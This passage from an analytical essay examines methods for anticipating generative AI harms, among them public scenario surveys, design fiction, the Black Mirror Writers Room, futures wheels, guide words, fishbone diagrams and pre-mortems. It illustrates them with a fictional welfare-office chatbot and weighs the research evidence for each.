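In each of these exercises, participants think of the fault themselves. Researchers can instead describe a fault and ask what would follow. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, many of them based on reported incidents. There were two scenarios for each of 12 failure modes, which are recurring ways in which generative AI goes wrong, such as inventing facts, ignoring common sense or helping someone with bad intentions. Eight experts checked the scenarios, with four reviewing each one. For 21 of the 24, at least three of the four agreed that the intended failure explained the outcome.

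The 960 participants, all in the US, took the survey in August and September 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person one scenario in one of two forms. In one scenario, participants imagined asking Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend with an allergy was coming to dinner. Half then learned that the recipe included a cereal containing nuts, and said how likely such a mistake was. The other half learned nothing more and said what could go wrong. Everyone then described a possible consequence and rated its likelihood. There were 48 versions in all, so about 20 people saw each one.

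Participants asked to imagine a failure mostly described bad output, with about 28 per cent describing poor-quality answers and 27 per cent describing invented facts. Very few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data, though both are common in publicly reported incidents. Li and colleagues infer that people notice the faults they meet as users and overlook those that arise earlier, when a company designs or releases a model. They concede that the study's design may have contributed, because most scenarios cast the participant as the user and few people imagine themselves doing harm.

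The consequences varied much less between the two forms. Whether or not participants knew about the nuts, they thought of bodily injury. In another scenario, where Waso tells the host of a trivia night that no African country begins with K, they thought of wasted time, false beliefs and lost trust. Both scenarios involve the same failure of common sense, so the harm people imagined depended more on the setting than on the fault. When the survey asked about AI's impact in general, the negative answers were mostly about lost jobs, lost creativity and the environment. When given a concrete scenario, participants also raised financial, physical and legal harm.

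Researchers may be able to learn about consequences just by describing an ordinary situation and letting people continue it, but to learn about hidden causes, such as what a company does with its users' data, they probably have to supply the cause themselves.

### Whether a wider group finds different harms

The main argument for including the public is that they think of harms experts miss, and some evidence supports this. Mun and colleagues compared their results with published expert lists. The themes overlapped, but participants added stalled progress and distrust of institutions, and gave more detail about distrust of AI. The experts covered environmental harm and the labour behind training data more fully. In the legal study, six of the 25 legal professionals in each region wrote about AI that manages a firm's cases, and no citizen did. Citizens were more worried than the professionals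 about vague answers.

But these comparisons are inconclusive, because the expert lists came from a different kind of exercise, and the method as well as the people may explain the difference. The legal study did give professionals and citizens the same task, but it compared them only on broad categories because most of the narrower labels occurred too rarely. It therefore shows which group wrote more about injustice, but not which group thought of new harms. A better test would give experts and the public the same prompt, then have independent judges, without knowing who wrote each response, mark every harm that is not on an existing list.

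Sceptics may suspect that scenarios written by the public mostly repeat the news. In one story from the legal study, a young Portuguese lawyer relies on a program that cites an invented precedent, and her client goes to prison. The central event was not new, because a New York lawyer had already become notorious in 2023 for citing invented cases in a court filing. The writer did add that the program was trained on the documents of large law firms and gave poorer clients worse strategies.

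In the Waso study, however, participants seldom named malicious use, which they would have done often if they had simply repeated the news. Experience seems a better explanation for the failures they thought of themselves, while news coverage may have more effect on how likely they think a failure is. They rated failures in how people use AI as especially likely, which are also the failures that incident reports describe most. Everyone who read about pupils having Waso write their essays thought it very likely. Environmental harm was uncommon in the *Particip-AI* answers, but 12 per cent of the later participants raised it without a prompt, and Li and colleagues suggest that media coverage may be the reason. A harm that appears in many stories may therefore be well known rather than probable, and analysts who rank risks by counting stories will tend to put the familiar ones first.

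### Knowledge and recruitment

Participants may also know too little to imagine the technology correctly. One person in the Waso study believed that AI was unbiased and based on facts. The usual reply is that participants can supply knowledge of their own lives or work while researchers supply the technical knowledge. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, took this approach in six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. They chose people for their experience in these fields and did not require technical knowledge of generative AI. They taught a session on the technology early in each workshop and corrected misconceptions during the discussion. An online survey reaches more people for less money, but it cannot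 correct misconceptions in this way.

Teaching has its own drawback, because participants may repeat what they have just learned. The briefing in the legal study put inaccuracy first among the technology's weaknesses, and the most common risk in all four groups then centered on inaccuracy, though the writers might have chosen it anyway. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that biased instructions can produce equally biased stories. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning writers to different briefings, much as the Waso study varied what people knew about the failure.

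Recruitment can also distort the results. In the Waso study, 85 per cent of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. This affected which harms came up, since the few participants who used no generative AI were more likely to object to how developers collect data. One of them called it theft. A sample with more non-users would probably have made that concern look less obscure.

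*Particip-AI* dealt with part of this problem by recruiting equal numbers from each ethnic and age group. But its participants all belonged to an online panel, and a claimant who has no internet connection or cannot read English well is unlikely to join one. The legal study let people write in their native language but required enough English to follow the instructions. Kieslich and colleagues admit that some marginalised groups will be unable or unwilling to take part. For those who might, they recommend building trust first, learning the community's history, and including researchers from different cultural backgrounds in the design and analysis. This takes much longer than advertising on Prolific, but they argue that protecting people need not be cheap.

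### Consultation that changes nothing

Even a well-recruited group may have no influence. Kieslich and colleagues point out that neither the EU AI Act nor the American government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk requires companies to involve citizens or vulnerable groups. Companies can decide which risks are acceptable, and many prefer standardised measurements, which stories do not provide. The researchers therefore do not expect companies to adopt the method voluntarily and want policymakers to require it.

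Li and colleagues warn against giving users and the public responsibility without power. Participants in their study seem aware of this problem. When asked who should address the harms of generative AI, 49 per cent named governments, 47 per cent AI companies and only 7 per cent the general public. One participant proposed a council of scientists and programmers, but expected the industry to disregard consumers anyway.

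How serious this objection is depends on what participation is for. If the purpose is to find risks, a hundred stories can be worth the money even when the writers have no say afterwards, because one good story may lead a developer to add a question about insurance. The claim that participation makes AI more democratic requires much more, since people have not shared in a decision if nobody had to listen to them. A legal duty to consult would not be enough, because a company could pay for the stories, file them and release the product unchanged. The law would also have to require the company to publish the harms participants raised, what it did about each, and its reasons where it did nothing.

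## Speculative design and design fiction

The stories in the last section describe a technology for the reader to picture. Designers make something from the imagined future, such as an advert, a public notice, a consent form or a working screen, and let people look at it or use it.

Suppose a designer mocks up the letter that the welfare office would send to the claimant who trusted its chatbot. A story writer can simply state that the office rejected her claim, but the letter must include a reason, a department's name, a telephone number and a paragraph about appeals. The designer has to decide whether the office admits that its chatbot gave her the date, whether it writes to her in any language other than English, and whether she can submit the chat as evidence. A housing lawyer who reads the draft might ask whether the office keeps a record of its chats. The office can answer that question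 now, before any claimant receives such a letter.

### Objects, stories and the names for them

*A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies* (Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo, 2026) reviews 32 case studies, published between 2014 and 2024, in which researchers used design futures methods to think about the ethics of a technology. It traces speculative design, which often looks at the far future, to Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who wrote *Speculative Everything* (2013). Design fiction, which Julian Bleecker described in a 2009 essay, usually stays closer to the present and places its object inside a story. David Kirby, who studied technology in popular films, called such an object a diegetic prototype, meaning that it exists and works in the world of the story. If the fiction succeeds, the audience suspends disbelief and reacts to the object as though people already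 used it.

Researchers apply these names loosely. Bleecker tied design fiction to making things, yet Mauri and colleagues found that many recent projects with that label offer only a written scenario. They therefore sorted the projects by what people produced. A storyworld is a whole fictional setting with no particular plot. A scenario follows certain characters through events in that setting, such as a day in the life of a chatbot called Vincent. An artefact is an object from the imagined world, such as a fictional informed consent document or a "documentary from the future". A concept is only an early sketch of a product, such as annotated drawings of wearables that would let animals play chase.

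Whether a project makes artefacts or writes scenarios seems to affect what people notice. Projects that made artefacts mostly identified specific risks, such as privacy breaches or bias, while those that wrote scenarios more often identified wider social effects and conflicts between values. Mauri and colleagues suggest that an object shows a small part of a future and so draws attention to its immediate consequences, whereas a story can follow several people over time. This is plausible, but researchers who were already looking for privacy problems may simply have preferred to build an object. The 32 case studies cannot distinguish between these explanations because their topics and participants also differed.

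### The steps of a session

Most projects in the review were workshops lasting a few hours. Mauri and colleagues divide the work into five stages, though only the second appears in every project. Here is how the welfare office might go through all five.

1. **Exploration.** The team picks the chatbot as its technology and learns how people use it, by interviewing front-desk staff and reading complaints.
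2. **Generation.** Participants make something from a future in which most claimants rely on the chatbot. It might be the rejection letter, or a poster telling claimants that the office has closed its telephone line. They often begin with a rough sketch and refine it after discussion.
3. **Interaction.** People use the object. A claimant reads the letter and tries to work out how to appeal.
4. **Reflection.** The group discusses what happened. The facilitator might ask who could not have used the letter, who else would be affected (a landlord, or a child in the household), and what would change if every office in the country adopted the same system.
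5. **Analysis.** Researchers label and group the harms in the objects and the recorded discussion, as they do with written stories.

The last stage is sometimes unnecessary. Mauri and colleagues found that participants who made the objects usually also named the ethical problems during the session, whereas researchers who made the objects usually identified the harms later, from interviews and transcripts. So a team that wants to know what claimants worry about should probably let them draft the letter rather than only comment on it.

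### The Black Mirror Writers Room

The Black Mirror Writers Room, one of the better-known exercises, needs no design skill. It is named after the British television series *Black Mirror*, which tells dark stories about technology. *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) describes it as a way for students to speculate about the future harms of current technologies. Dozens of instructors have used it in technical computing classes and ethics courses.

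*Critiquing Computing Artifacts through Programming Satirical Python Scripts* (2023) summarises the steps. Small groups choose an issue or a technology, imagine how it could develop and what harm could result, and discuss whose story would best convey the warning. They then write a short pitch for an episode. Choosing a protagonist makes the group describe how a particular person suffers from "bias" instead of writing about it in general. A group that chooses the claimant's landlord will find different harms from one that chooses the claimant.

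Casey Fiesler also ran the exercise for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In the session that Mozilla's *The Black Mirror Writers' Room* describes, participants start with a technology that already troubles them and imagine its next stage. After plotting the episode, they consider what people could do now, through regulation, design or social change, to avoid that future. They also mock up their plot summaries to look like material for real episodes, so that others can share them.

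Some computer scientists have objected to this kind of speculation. When the Future of Computing Academy suggested that they discuss possible negative effects in their papers, they complained that nobody could know what bad things might happen. An essay on the website How We Get to Next accepts that the task requires speculation and treats this as a reason to teach it. That seems right, since researchers who never practise imagining harms won't get better at it by waiting for certainty. But practice is only useful if someone can tell a good guess from a bad one, and an episode pitch has no built-in way to check.

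The evidence for the exercise comes mainly from teachers and students. Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 people, and *Critiquing Computing Artifacts* reports that students and instructors received the exercise extremely well. This is a good reason to keep using it in teaching, but it doesn't establish that the students found risks that a checklist would have missed.

### A design fiction study of AI "manager clones"

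Design fiction is more useful for research when the technology barely exists, because there are few users to interview. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied design fiction to AI agents that imitate a particular manager's appearance, behaviour and way of communicating. Some would only stand in for the manager at a meeting, while others would also approve requests or make decisions. A few executives have already released AI versions of themselves, but most workers have never dealt with one.

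The researchers held six two-hour workshops, each with both managers and workers. The 23 participants, 13 managers and 10 workers without supervisory duties, were aged 24 to 45 and came from fields such as media, design, education and healthcare. To stop the managers from dominating, the researchers gave everyone set turns to speak, rotated the order and encouraged workers to challenge what managers proposed.

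Participants began with three to five real occasions when a manager's presence or absence made a difference. They imagined how each would have gone with a clone in the manager's place, chose one, and spent 15 minutes writing a story about it. When someone read a story aloud, the others responded as if they were managers or workers in it. The group then discussed what clones should and should not do. Most of the fiction was written, but one participant drew a storyboard in which a clone forgets an earlier conversation.

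In their stories, participants imagined many benefits, such as clones attending meetings during a family emergency, passing workers' complaints to management without softening them, approving invoices and giving junior staff quick advice. They also feared harm at three levels.

| Level | Managers' fears | Workers' fears |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Taking the blame for something the clone said; losing their own skills | Taking the blame after following the clone's advice; fewer chances to impress the boss |
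| Between people | Losing touch with their staff | Feeling unworthy of the manager's time; not knowing whether the boss or the clone wrote a message |
| Organisation | Less of the competition that has driven innovation | More routine work for those who cannot or will not use agents |

The best findings concern small losses that a list of technical faults would omit. One worker explained that her weekly update to her boss, which a manager might gladly hand to a clone, was also her chance to build rapport and earn a promotion. In one manager's story, the narrator talks to his staff so rarely that he forgets new employees' names and faces. A vice-president who found the induction of new staff repetitive thought a clone could take it over completely, but a worker with one to two years' experience said induction was exactly when she would want a real person. Some participants proposed giving workers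 a protected right to ask for a human.

In each of these examples, the clone does what the manager wants without malfunctioning, and the harm falls on someone who had relied on the old arrangement. A company that tested only the clone's accuracy would not find this problem.

The study doesn't show how common such harms would be, and Hu and colleagues treat the exaggerations in the stories as clues to people's assumptions about work, not as predictions. The findings fall into three levels partly because the researchers asked about effects on individuals, teams and organisations in the final discussion. The stories themselves are better evidence than this overall pattern, because participants wrote them before that discussion.

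### A test with healthcare stories

Unlike the work discussed so far, *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares people who used fiction with people who did not. The researchers recruited 45 people through university mailing lists and community forums and randomly divided them into three groups of 15. Most were students or professionals in computing and related fields, and all had some prior interest or coursework in AI ethics.

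All participants took a tutorial of about 15 minutes and then filled in part of a model card, a document that describes an AI system's purpose and limits. They had to write at least two good and two bad uses of the system, stating who used it, what information it received, what it did and what resulted. One group did this straight after the tutorial. Before writing, the second group read two short stories generated by a language model, one happy and one unhappy, about a health tool such as an app that estimates the carbohydrates in a photographed meal. The third group explored such stories in a 15-minute discussion with AI characters playing a moderator and two experts.

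Two people then sorted the harms in the answers into 17 types.

| | No story | Story only | Story and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms classified | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm mentioned | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three most common types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

People who read the stories and also had the discussion mentioned all 17 types, while those who only read the stories mentioned 10. In the group without stories, 79.1 per cent of answers concerned privacy, well-being, or loss of a service or benefit, and the last of these made up about a quarter of the group's answers. The headline result, which Zhao and colleagues repeat in the version published in July 2026, mistakenly credits all 17 types to story users in general and describes the 79.1 per cent as covering only privacy and well-being.

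Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. If pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into type i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is zero when every answer falls into the same type and reaches its maximum, log₂ 17 or about 4.09, when all 17 types are equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. That number is about 5 for the group without stories, 7.6 for readers and 13 for the discussion group. The number of harms hardly differed between the groups, so the discussion group's list was not broader just because its members wrote much more.

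The numbers are still less reliable than they look. Seven types appeared only in the discussion group and together account for only 15 answers. Four of the 17 types are based on a single answer each. The two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so another pair might have sorted some answers differently. Zhao and colleagues report that the differences in entropy are highly significant, with test statistics in the hundreds. Statistics that large from 45 people probably reflect how many times the researchers resampled the data by computer, and are weak evidence that 45 other people would respond in the same way.

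It's also unclear what caused the difference. Both story groups saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harms and benefits, and the discussion group had more time and extra conversation. The language model that generated the stories was told to include cases in which a system misreads someone because of their background or identity, so participants who then wrote about culture or social groups may have repeated a harm they had just read about. Copying a relevant harm from a story may still improve a model card, but it is weaker evidence that stories stimulate the imagination.

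### Whether more kinds of harm means better answers

Zhao and colleagues counted the variety of harms without checking whether any were correct, severe or possible to act on. A group could therefore cover all 17 types by writing one far-fetched harm for each, while another could cover only one type that turns out to cause nearly all the damage. Zhao and colleagues accept that variety is different from accuracy, but argue that variety matters more at an early stage, when the danger is that people consider only familiar risks.

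Some of the quoted answers illustrate the problem. One person in the storytelling condition wrote about deepfakes, which people have used to create explicit videos without consent. Another wrote about a recruitment program that learned bias from past hiring decisions. Both harms are real, but the systems in the study were health tools. Adding these harms to the list for a carbohydrate counter would make the list broader but less useful.

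However, the group without stories may have given narrow answers because privacy, well-being and loss of service are the main risks of a health app. To find out, researchers would need to ask clinicians and patients to judge each answer without knowing which group it came from, or compare the answers with faults that appear after release. Until then, the study supports using stories to produce a longer list of possible risks, which people then have to check.

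### Criticisms of speculative design

Critics have long called speculative design elitist, because a small group of designers imagined everyone else's future. Early attempts to include the public were often exhibitions, where visitors could interpret the objects but had no part in making them. Mauri and colleagues find that participants now do more of the work in many projects, which is the usual reply to this criticism. But in two of the four patterns they describe, researchers still make most of the objects and scenarios, and participants respond to them. Participants can also be a narrow group. The healthcare study relied mostly on people with technical backgrounds, and Zhao and colleagues warn that its findings may not apply to patients or clinicians.

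Another complaint is that the method pulls people towards dystopia. Some teachers intend this. *Black Mirror Pedagogy* describes two classroom activities that use dystopian fiction to help students develop "technoskeptical imaginations". But a session in which people imagine only disasters is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a product, because it gives no information about what people would lose without the product.

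The tilt isn't inevitable. The manager clone workshops and the healthcare study both included questions about benefits, and people in the healthcare study who used stories named a wider range of both benefits and harms. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) used the Writers Room in workshops that drew on Afrofuturism, a tradition that imagines the future from Black perspectives. Participants criticised existing systems in their episodes but also imagined liberating alternatives, with themes of survival and resistance. The workshops also partly answer the charge of elitism, since they were meant to involve a wider group of people in imagining technology.

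A session can also provoke a good discussion without leading to any change. Facilitators can reduce this risk by requiring a next step. Fiesler's session for Mozilla ended with ideas for avoiding the imagined future, and the healthcare study asked for a remedy for every bad use. But these remain suggestions until someone with authority over the product agrees to carry them out. Exercises inside companies may have an advantage here. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes Judgment Call, a game that combines design fiction with role-play and prompts product teams to discuss trade-offs and document their decisions. A manager can then at least check later whether the team followed them.

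The evidence is weakest on whether these methods affect products. The outcomes in the review by Mauri and colleagues are kinds of ethical reflection, such as naming a risk or a conflict of values, rather than changes to a design. They report that most of the papers documented neither the process nor its outcomes thoroughly. They also included only papers that other researchers had cited, and describe the activities as having already succeeded in starting ethical discussions, so the review probably omits workshops that failed to do so. The healthcare study measured only short-term reflection.

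Defenders can argue that companies seldom publish the reasons for a design change, so these methods may have had influence that outsiders haven't seen. But that possibility gives a sceptical manager no reason to pay for a workshop. A stronger argument is that the exercise can be cheap. The welfare office could show its mock rejection letter to ten claimants in an afternoon, write down every fault they point out, and check six months later which of them it has fixed.

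## Tracing consequences forwards and causes backwards

The mock rejection letter lets a team examine one bad outcome closely. To find others, the team can start from an event and keep asking what it would lead to, or start from a harm and keep asking what could have caused it.

The welfare office can try both. Suppose that after the law changed, it corrected its chatbot by adding a written instruction that claimants have thirty days to renew their housing benefit. Some months later, the developer replaces the underlying model with a newer version that follows the instruction less reliably, and the chatbot goes back to telling people they have sixty days.

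### The futures wheel

A futures wheel is a diagram that starts from one change and records its consequences in rings. Glenn (2021) recounts in *The Futures Wheel* that he invented it in 1971 as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education. Futurists and corporate planners adopted it, and the United Nations Development Programme now has a guide to it, *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*.

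The session leader writes the event in the middle of a sheet of paper, asks the group what follows from it, and draws a spoke to each answer. When the first ring is complete, the leader tells the group to forget the event and say what follows from each answer in the ring. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) words the question as "If this occurs, then what happens next?" and says three rounds are usually enough to bring out the main effects. The study also used language models to simulate such sessions.

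Here are some branches of a wheel with the wrong deadline at its centre.

| First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants file late | The office stops their housing benefit | They fall behind on rent, and some lose their homes |
| Claimants file late | Those whose claims the office rejects appeal | Staff move from new claims to appeals, so new claimants wait longer for a first payment |
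| Some claimants notice the error and stop trusting the chatbot | They telephone the office instead | The queue grows, and other callers give up and ask the chatbot |
| Other offices that use the same model also give wrong deadlines | Late claims rise in many districts at once | Charities that could have helped one district run out of money |

The original welfare story already included the unpaid rent. The wheel adds the harm to charities and to new claimants, who may never have used the chatbot. A team can easily miss this harm when it tests the chatbot one conversation at a time.

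The branch about other offices treats things that occur together as cause and effect, an error Glenn warns against. The model update caused the wrong answers both in this office and elsewhere, so repairing one chatbot would not fix the others. The entry is still useful because it may lead the office to alert the others, but the team should redraw the wheel with the update at the centre. Glenn notes that people originally asked what necessarily goes with an event, not what it causes. With that question, the team could have included the other offices without making this error.

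Groups also tend to write about what they know. Economists, for example, mostly listed economic effects, so Glenn made a second version in which the group must consider a fixed set of areas, such as politics, culture, technology and education. Benefits officers might never write about schools unprompted, but with "education" on the sheet, one might point out that a child whose family loses its home may have to change schools mid-year.

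A group can fill the wheel quickly and edit it afterwards, or discuss each entry before adding it. Peter Wagschal, whom Glenn quotes, preferred to add only what everyone found plausible, because wheels soon lead to conclusions too speculative to be useful. But this rule lets anyone exclude a fact that only one person knows. If a front-desk worker says that claimants keep screenshots of their chats and her managers doubt it, the group would do better to write it down with a question mark and ask some claimants.

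The finished wheel shows little about when consequences would happen or how likely they are, as Glenn acknowledges. A claimant can lose her benefit within weeks, while the charities might take a year to run out of money. Later consequences are also less likely than they look. If each step has an even chance of following from the one before, the third has a one in eight chance of happening.

People who draw the rings may still miss wide social effects. Fröhling and colleagues held futures wheel sessions with 42 experts and 42 laypeople about four AI products, including a companion chatbot and a toy. Some participants could ask an AI for suggestions. Participants named between 13 and 33 risks per product, but in the narrowest set only 24 per cent were systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society.

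### Guide words

A team can only draw a wheel around an event it has already thought of. Guide words help it find more events. Chemical engineers developed the best-known version, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for process plants. The team divides the plant into parts, writes down what each part should do, and combines this with each word on a standard list, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". For a pipe that should carry coolant, "no" means no coolant arrives and "more" means too much arrives. For each deviation, the team then asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards exist.

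One function of the chatbot is to tell a claimant her renewal deadline when she asks. Here are three guide words applied to it.

| Guide word | Deviation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | After the update, the chatbot declines to answer legal questions and recommends a lawyer | A claimant who cannot afford a lawyer puts the form aside |
| More | The chatbot gives the renewal deadline and the longer deadline for appeals in one answer | She remembers the later date and files too late |
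| Late | The office corrects the chatbot after two weeks but contacts nobody who has already used it | People who asked during those weeks still file late |

None of these cases was on the wheel. In the first two, the chatbot says nothing false, so a test for wrong dates alone would miss them. In the "late" case, the chatbot would pass every test after the correction while claimants were still losing their benefit. To remedy this, the office would have to write to everyone who asked about deadlines during the fortnight when the chatbot was faulty, which it can do only if it has kept a record of the chats and knows who the users were.

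The words are vaguer when applied to language than to coolant. "More" could also mean too many days, which is the fault the team started with, or an answer so long that nobody reads to the end. This vagueness doesn't matter much while the purpose is to find ideas, but two teams using the same list will probably produce different results.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is less detailed than a HAZOP and takes less time. The team considers a larger part of the system, or all of it, and the facilitator asks questions that begin "what if" or "how could", using broad prompts such as human error or supplier failure. In the welfare office, the facilitator might ask "What if the developer changes the model without telling us?" or "What if a man asks on behalf of his mother?" A facilitator who doesn't know the work will ask poor questions.

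Neither technique is among the ten that Koessler and Schuett selected for catastrophic risks, though they mention that Zendel and colleagues adapted HAZOP to AI in 2015. The main difficulty is that the team needs a list of functions to apply the guide words to, so they suit a particular product better than the model behind it. The welfare office can list its chatbot's functions in an hour, but the developer of the underlying model can't. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what such a model can do depends on the context, the prompt, and the tools and other systems that people connect to it.

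Guide words also direct attention to deviations, so a team using them misses harms that occur when nothing malfunctions, like those people feared from manager clones. If the chatbot gave everyone the right date, the office might close its front desk to save money. A claimant who can't use a computer would then be worse off because the chatbot worked, and no guide word applied to "tell the claimant her deadline" would lead the team to consider her.

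### The fishbone diagram

A team that already has a particular harm in mind can use a fishbone diagram to work backwards to its causes. The team writes the harm at the head of the fish and draws a bone for each category of cause. It then adds causes to each bone by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" Koessler and Schuett recommend the method because it is simple and gives structure to brainstorming.

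Suppose the head reads "a claimant loses her housing benefit because she filed late". The team might draw five bones:

- **Model:** the new version follows the office's instruction less reliably.
- **Testing:** the office checks the chatbot when the law changes, but not when the model does.
- **Contract:** the developer has no duty to announce updates.
- **Paperwork:** the renewal form does not state the deadline, and the office stopped posting reminders when it launched the chatbot.
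- **Rules:** staff have no power to accept a late claim, even when the office caused the delay.

The wheel and the guide words both started from the chatbot, so the team could have used them at length without looking at the renewal form. When the team starts from the harm, it finds two causes, the form and the rule about late claims, that would hurt people even without the chatbot. It also finds what may be the cheapest remedy, printing the deadline on the form.

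The diagram is a poor record of how causes combine. If the team asks why nobody tested the chatbot after the update, the answer is that nobody at the office knew about it, and the reason for that is on the "contract" bone. The diagram therefore shows one chain as two separate causes. It also doesn't show that the wrong answer did damage only because the form lacked the correct information too. A fault tree, which connects causes with "and" and "or", can show this.

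Working backwards also finds only the causes of the harm at the head of the diagram. The new claimants who wait longer for their first payment would never appear on this one, so the team needed the wheel to see that they warranted a separate diagram.

### The pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, a group assumes that a failure has already happened and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. Collins's *The premortem* sets out Klein's procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or because of office politics. The members then take turns reading out one reason, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded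 them all. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

The announcement makes criticism part of the task, so a person who raises a problem no longer looks disloyal. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software to help the military plan air campaigns. A member who had said little until then wrote that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would solve this but had been reluctant to mention it. At the welfare office, a front-desk worker might write that claimants told her in the first week about the wrong date, and that she had nobody to report it to.

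#### The 30 per cent claim

Klein's article credited Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington with finding in 1989 that imagining that an event has already happened raises "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Advocates of the pre-mortem often make the broader claim that it improves foresight by 30 per cent.

Collins finds that this wording claims more than the study showed. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons. Someone who would have written ten reasons might write thirteen, and the extra three could all be wrong. The study is evidence that assuming a failure gives a team more to discuss, which is useful, but not that the team will be right more often.

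#### Later experiments

Collins describes the academic literature as thin but reports two later experiments. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five procedures. Students who did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. These changes are improvements only if the students started out overconfident and then proposed good solutions.

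Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing whether the risks were real. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a quality risk if it scored above 70 on both. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and were better at finding the rare, serious problems that the people in the historical case had missed.

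This is the best evidence for the method because it includes a comparison with actual events. But the 101 people made up only about 20 teams, all working on the same plan. A torpedo also has a fixed purpose and known parts, which makes it rather unlike a foundation model.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), a poster on three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total, reports less favourable results. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined having failed. Depending on the study, others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it also blamed their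 imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to take action to improve their results.

These were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a team reviewing a shared plan may behave differently. But the welfare office's managers might do the same thing, writing "the developer changed the model" and stopping there, even though they had decided not to test after updates. The leader could guard against this by asking everyone to name at least one cause the office could have prevented.

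### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem of a terrorist attack

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs applied the idea to a much larger failure, a major terrorist attack that AI had made possible. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained the work in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The researchers assumed an attack that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. They took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI that define a critical incident or critical risk in similar terms.

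The researchers identified current threats and weaknesses in the most capable models and worked through probable scenarios. They wanted to help prevent such an attack, and to prepare for the debate that would follow one so that governments could prevent a second. Preparing for that debate is an unusual but sensible use of a pre-mortem, since officials may have to make decisions within days of an attack.

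Casper expects such an attack to involve biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. He thinks the model would probably be either downloadable by anyone or controlled by its developer but poorly protected. A developer that controls access can combine safeguards such as filtering dangerous research out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring conversations and users. Casper considers the best combinations very secure, though not perfect. Far fewer reliable safeguards exist for downloadable models. What happens therefore depends largely on choices that companies and governments are making now.

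The prediction about the model is less specific than it sounds, since it excludes only models that a developer both controls and protects well. But if it is right, further improving the protections on the best-protected products will do less to prevent an attack than improving them on the others.

A pre-mortem provides no evidence that the assumed event is likely, because participants agree to treat it as certain. Casper believes that something of this kind will eventually happen, based on how dangerous AI capabilities have spread in recent years. He sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but says that dates are hard to give and that biological and chemical attacks are especially uncertain. There has been no major incident of either type, and researchers publish less about them. Besides the capability, an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out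 and can avoid being caught.

The choice of failure also determines which causes participants can find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of ordinary software. It expects the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Ten years of cheap, well-targeted recruitment videos might do great damage without any single incident crossing the Belfer Center's thresholds. A group that wanted to study this harm would have to begin with a different announcement, such as "extremist groups have doubled in size".

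### Feedback, competition and too many branches

Some futures are hard to trace with any of these techniques. One branch of the welfare office's wheel forms a loop. Claimants who distrust the chatbot phone the office, the queue grows, other callers give up and ask the chatbot, and more people get the wrong date. Glenn considers finding such loops one of the wheel's strengths, and gives the example of new highways that attract more drivers, whose congestion leads to more highways.

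But noticing a loop is not enough to know how much harm it does. Suppose that 100 wrong answers lead, through the longer queue, to another 40, those 40 to another 16, and so on. The total approaches

100 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167

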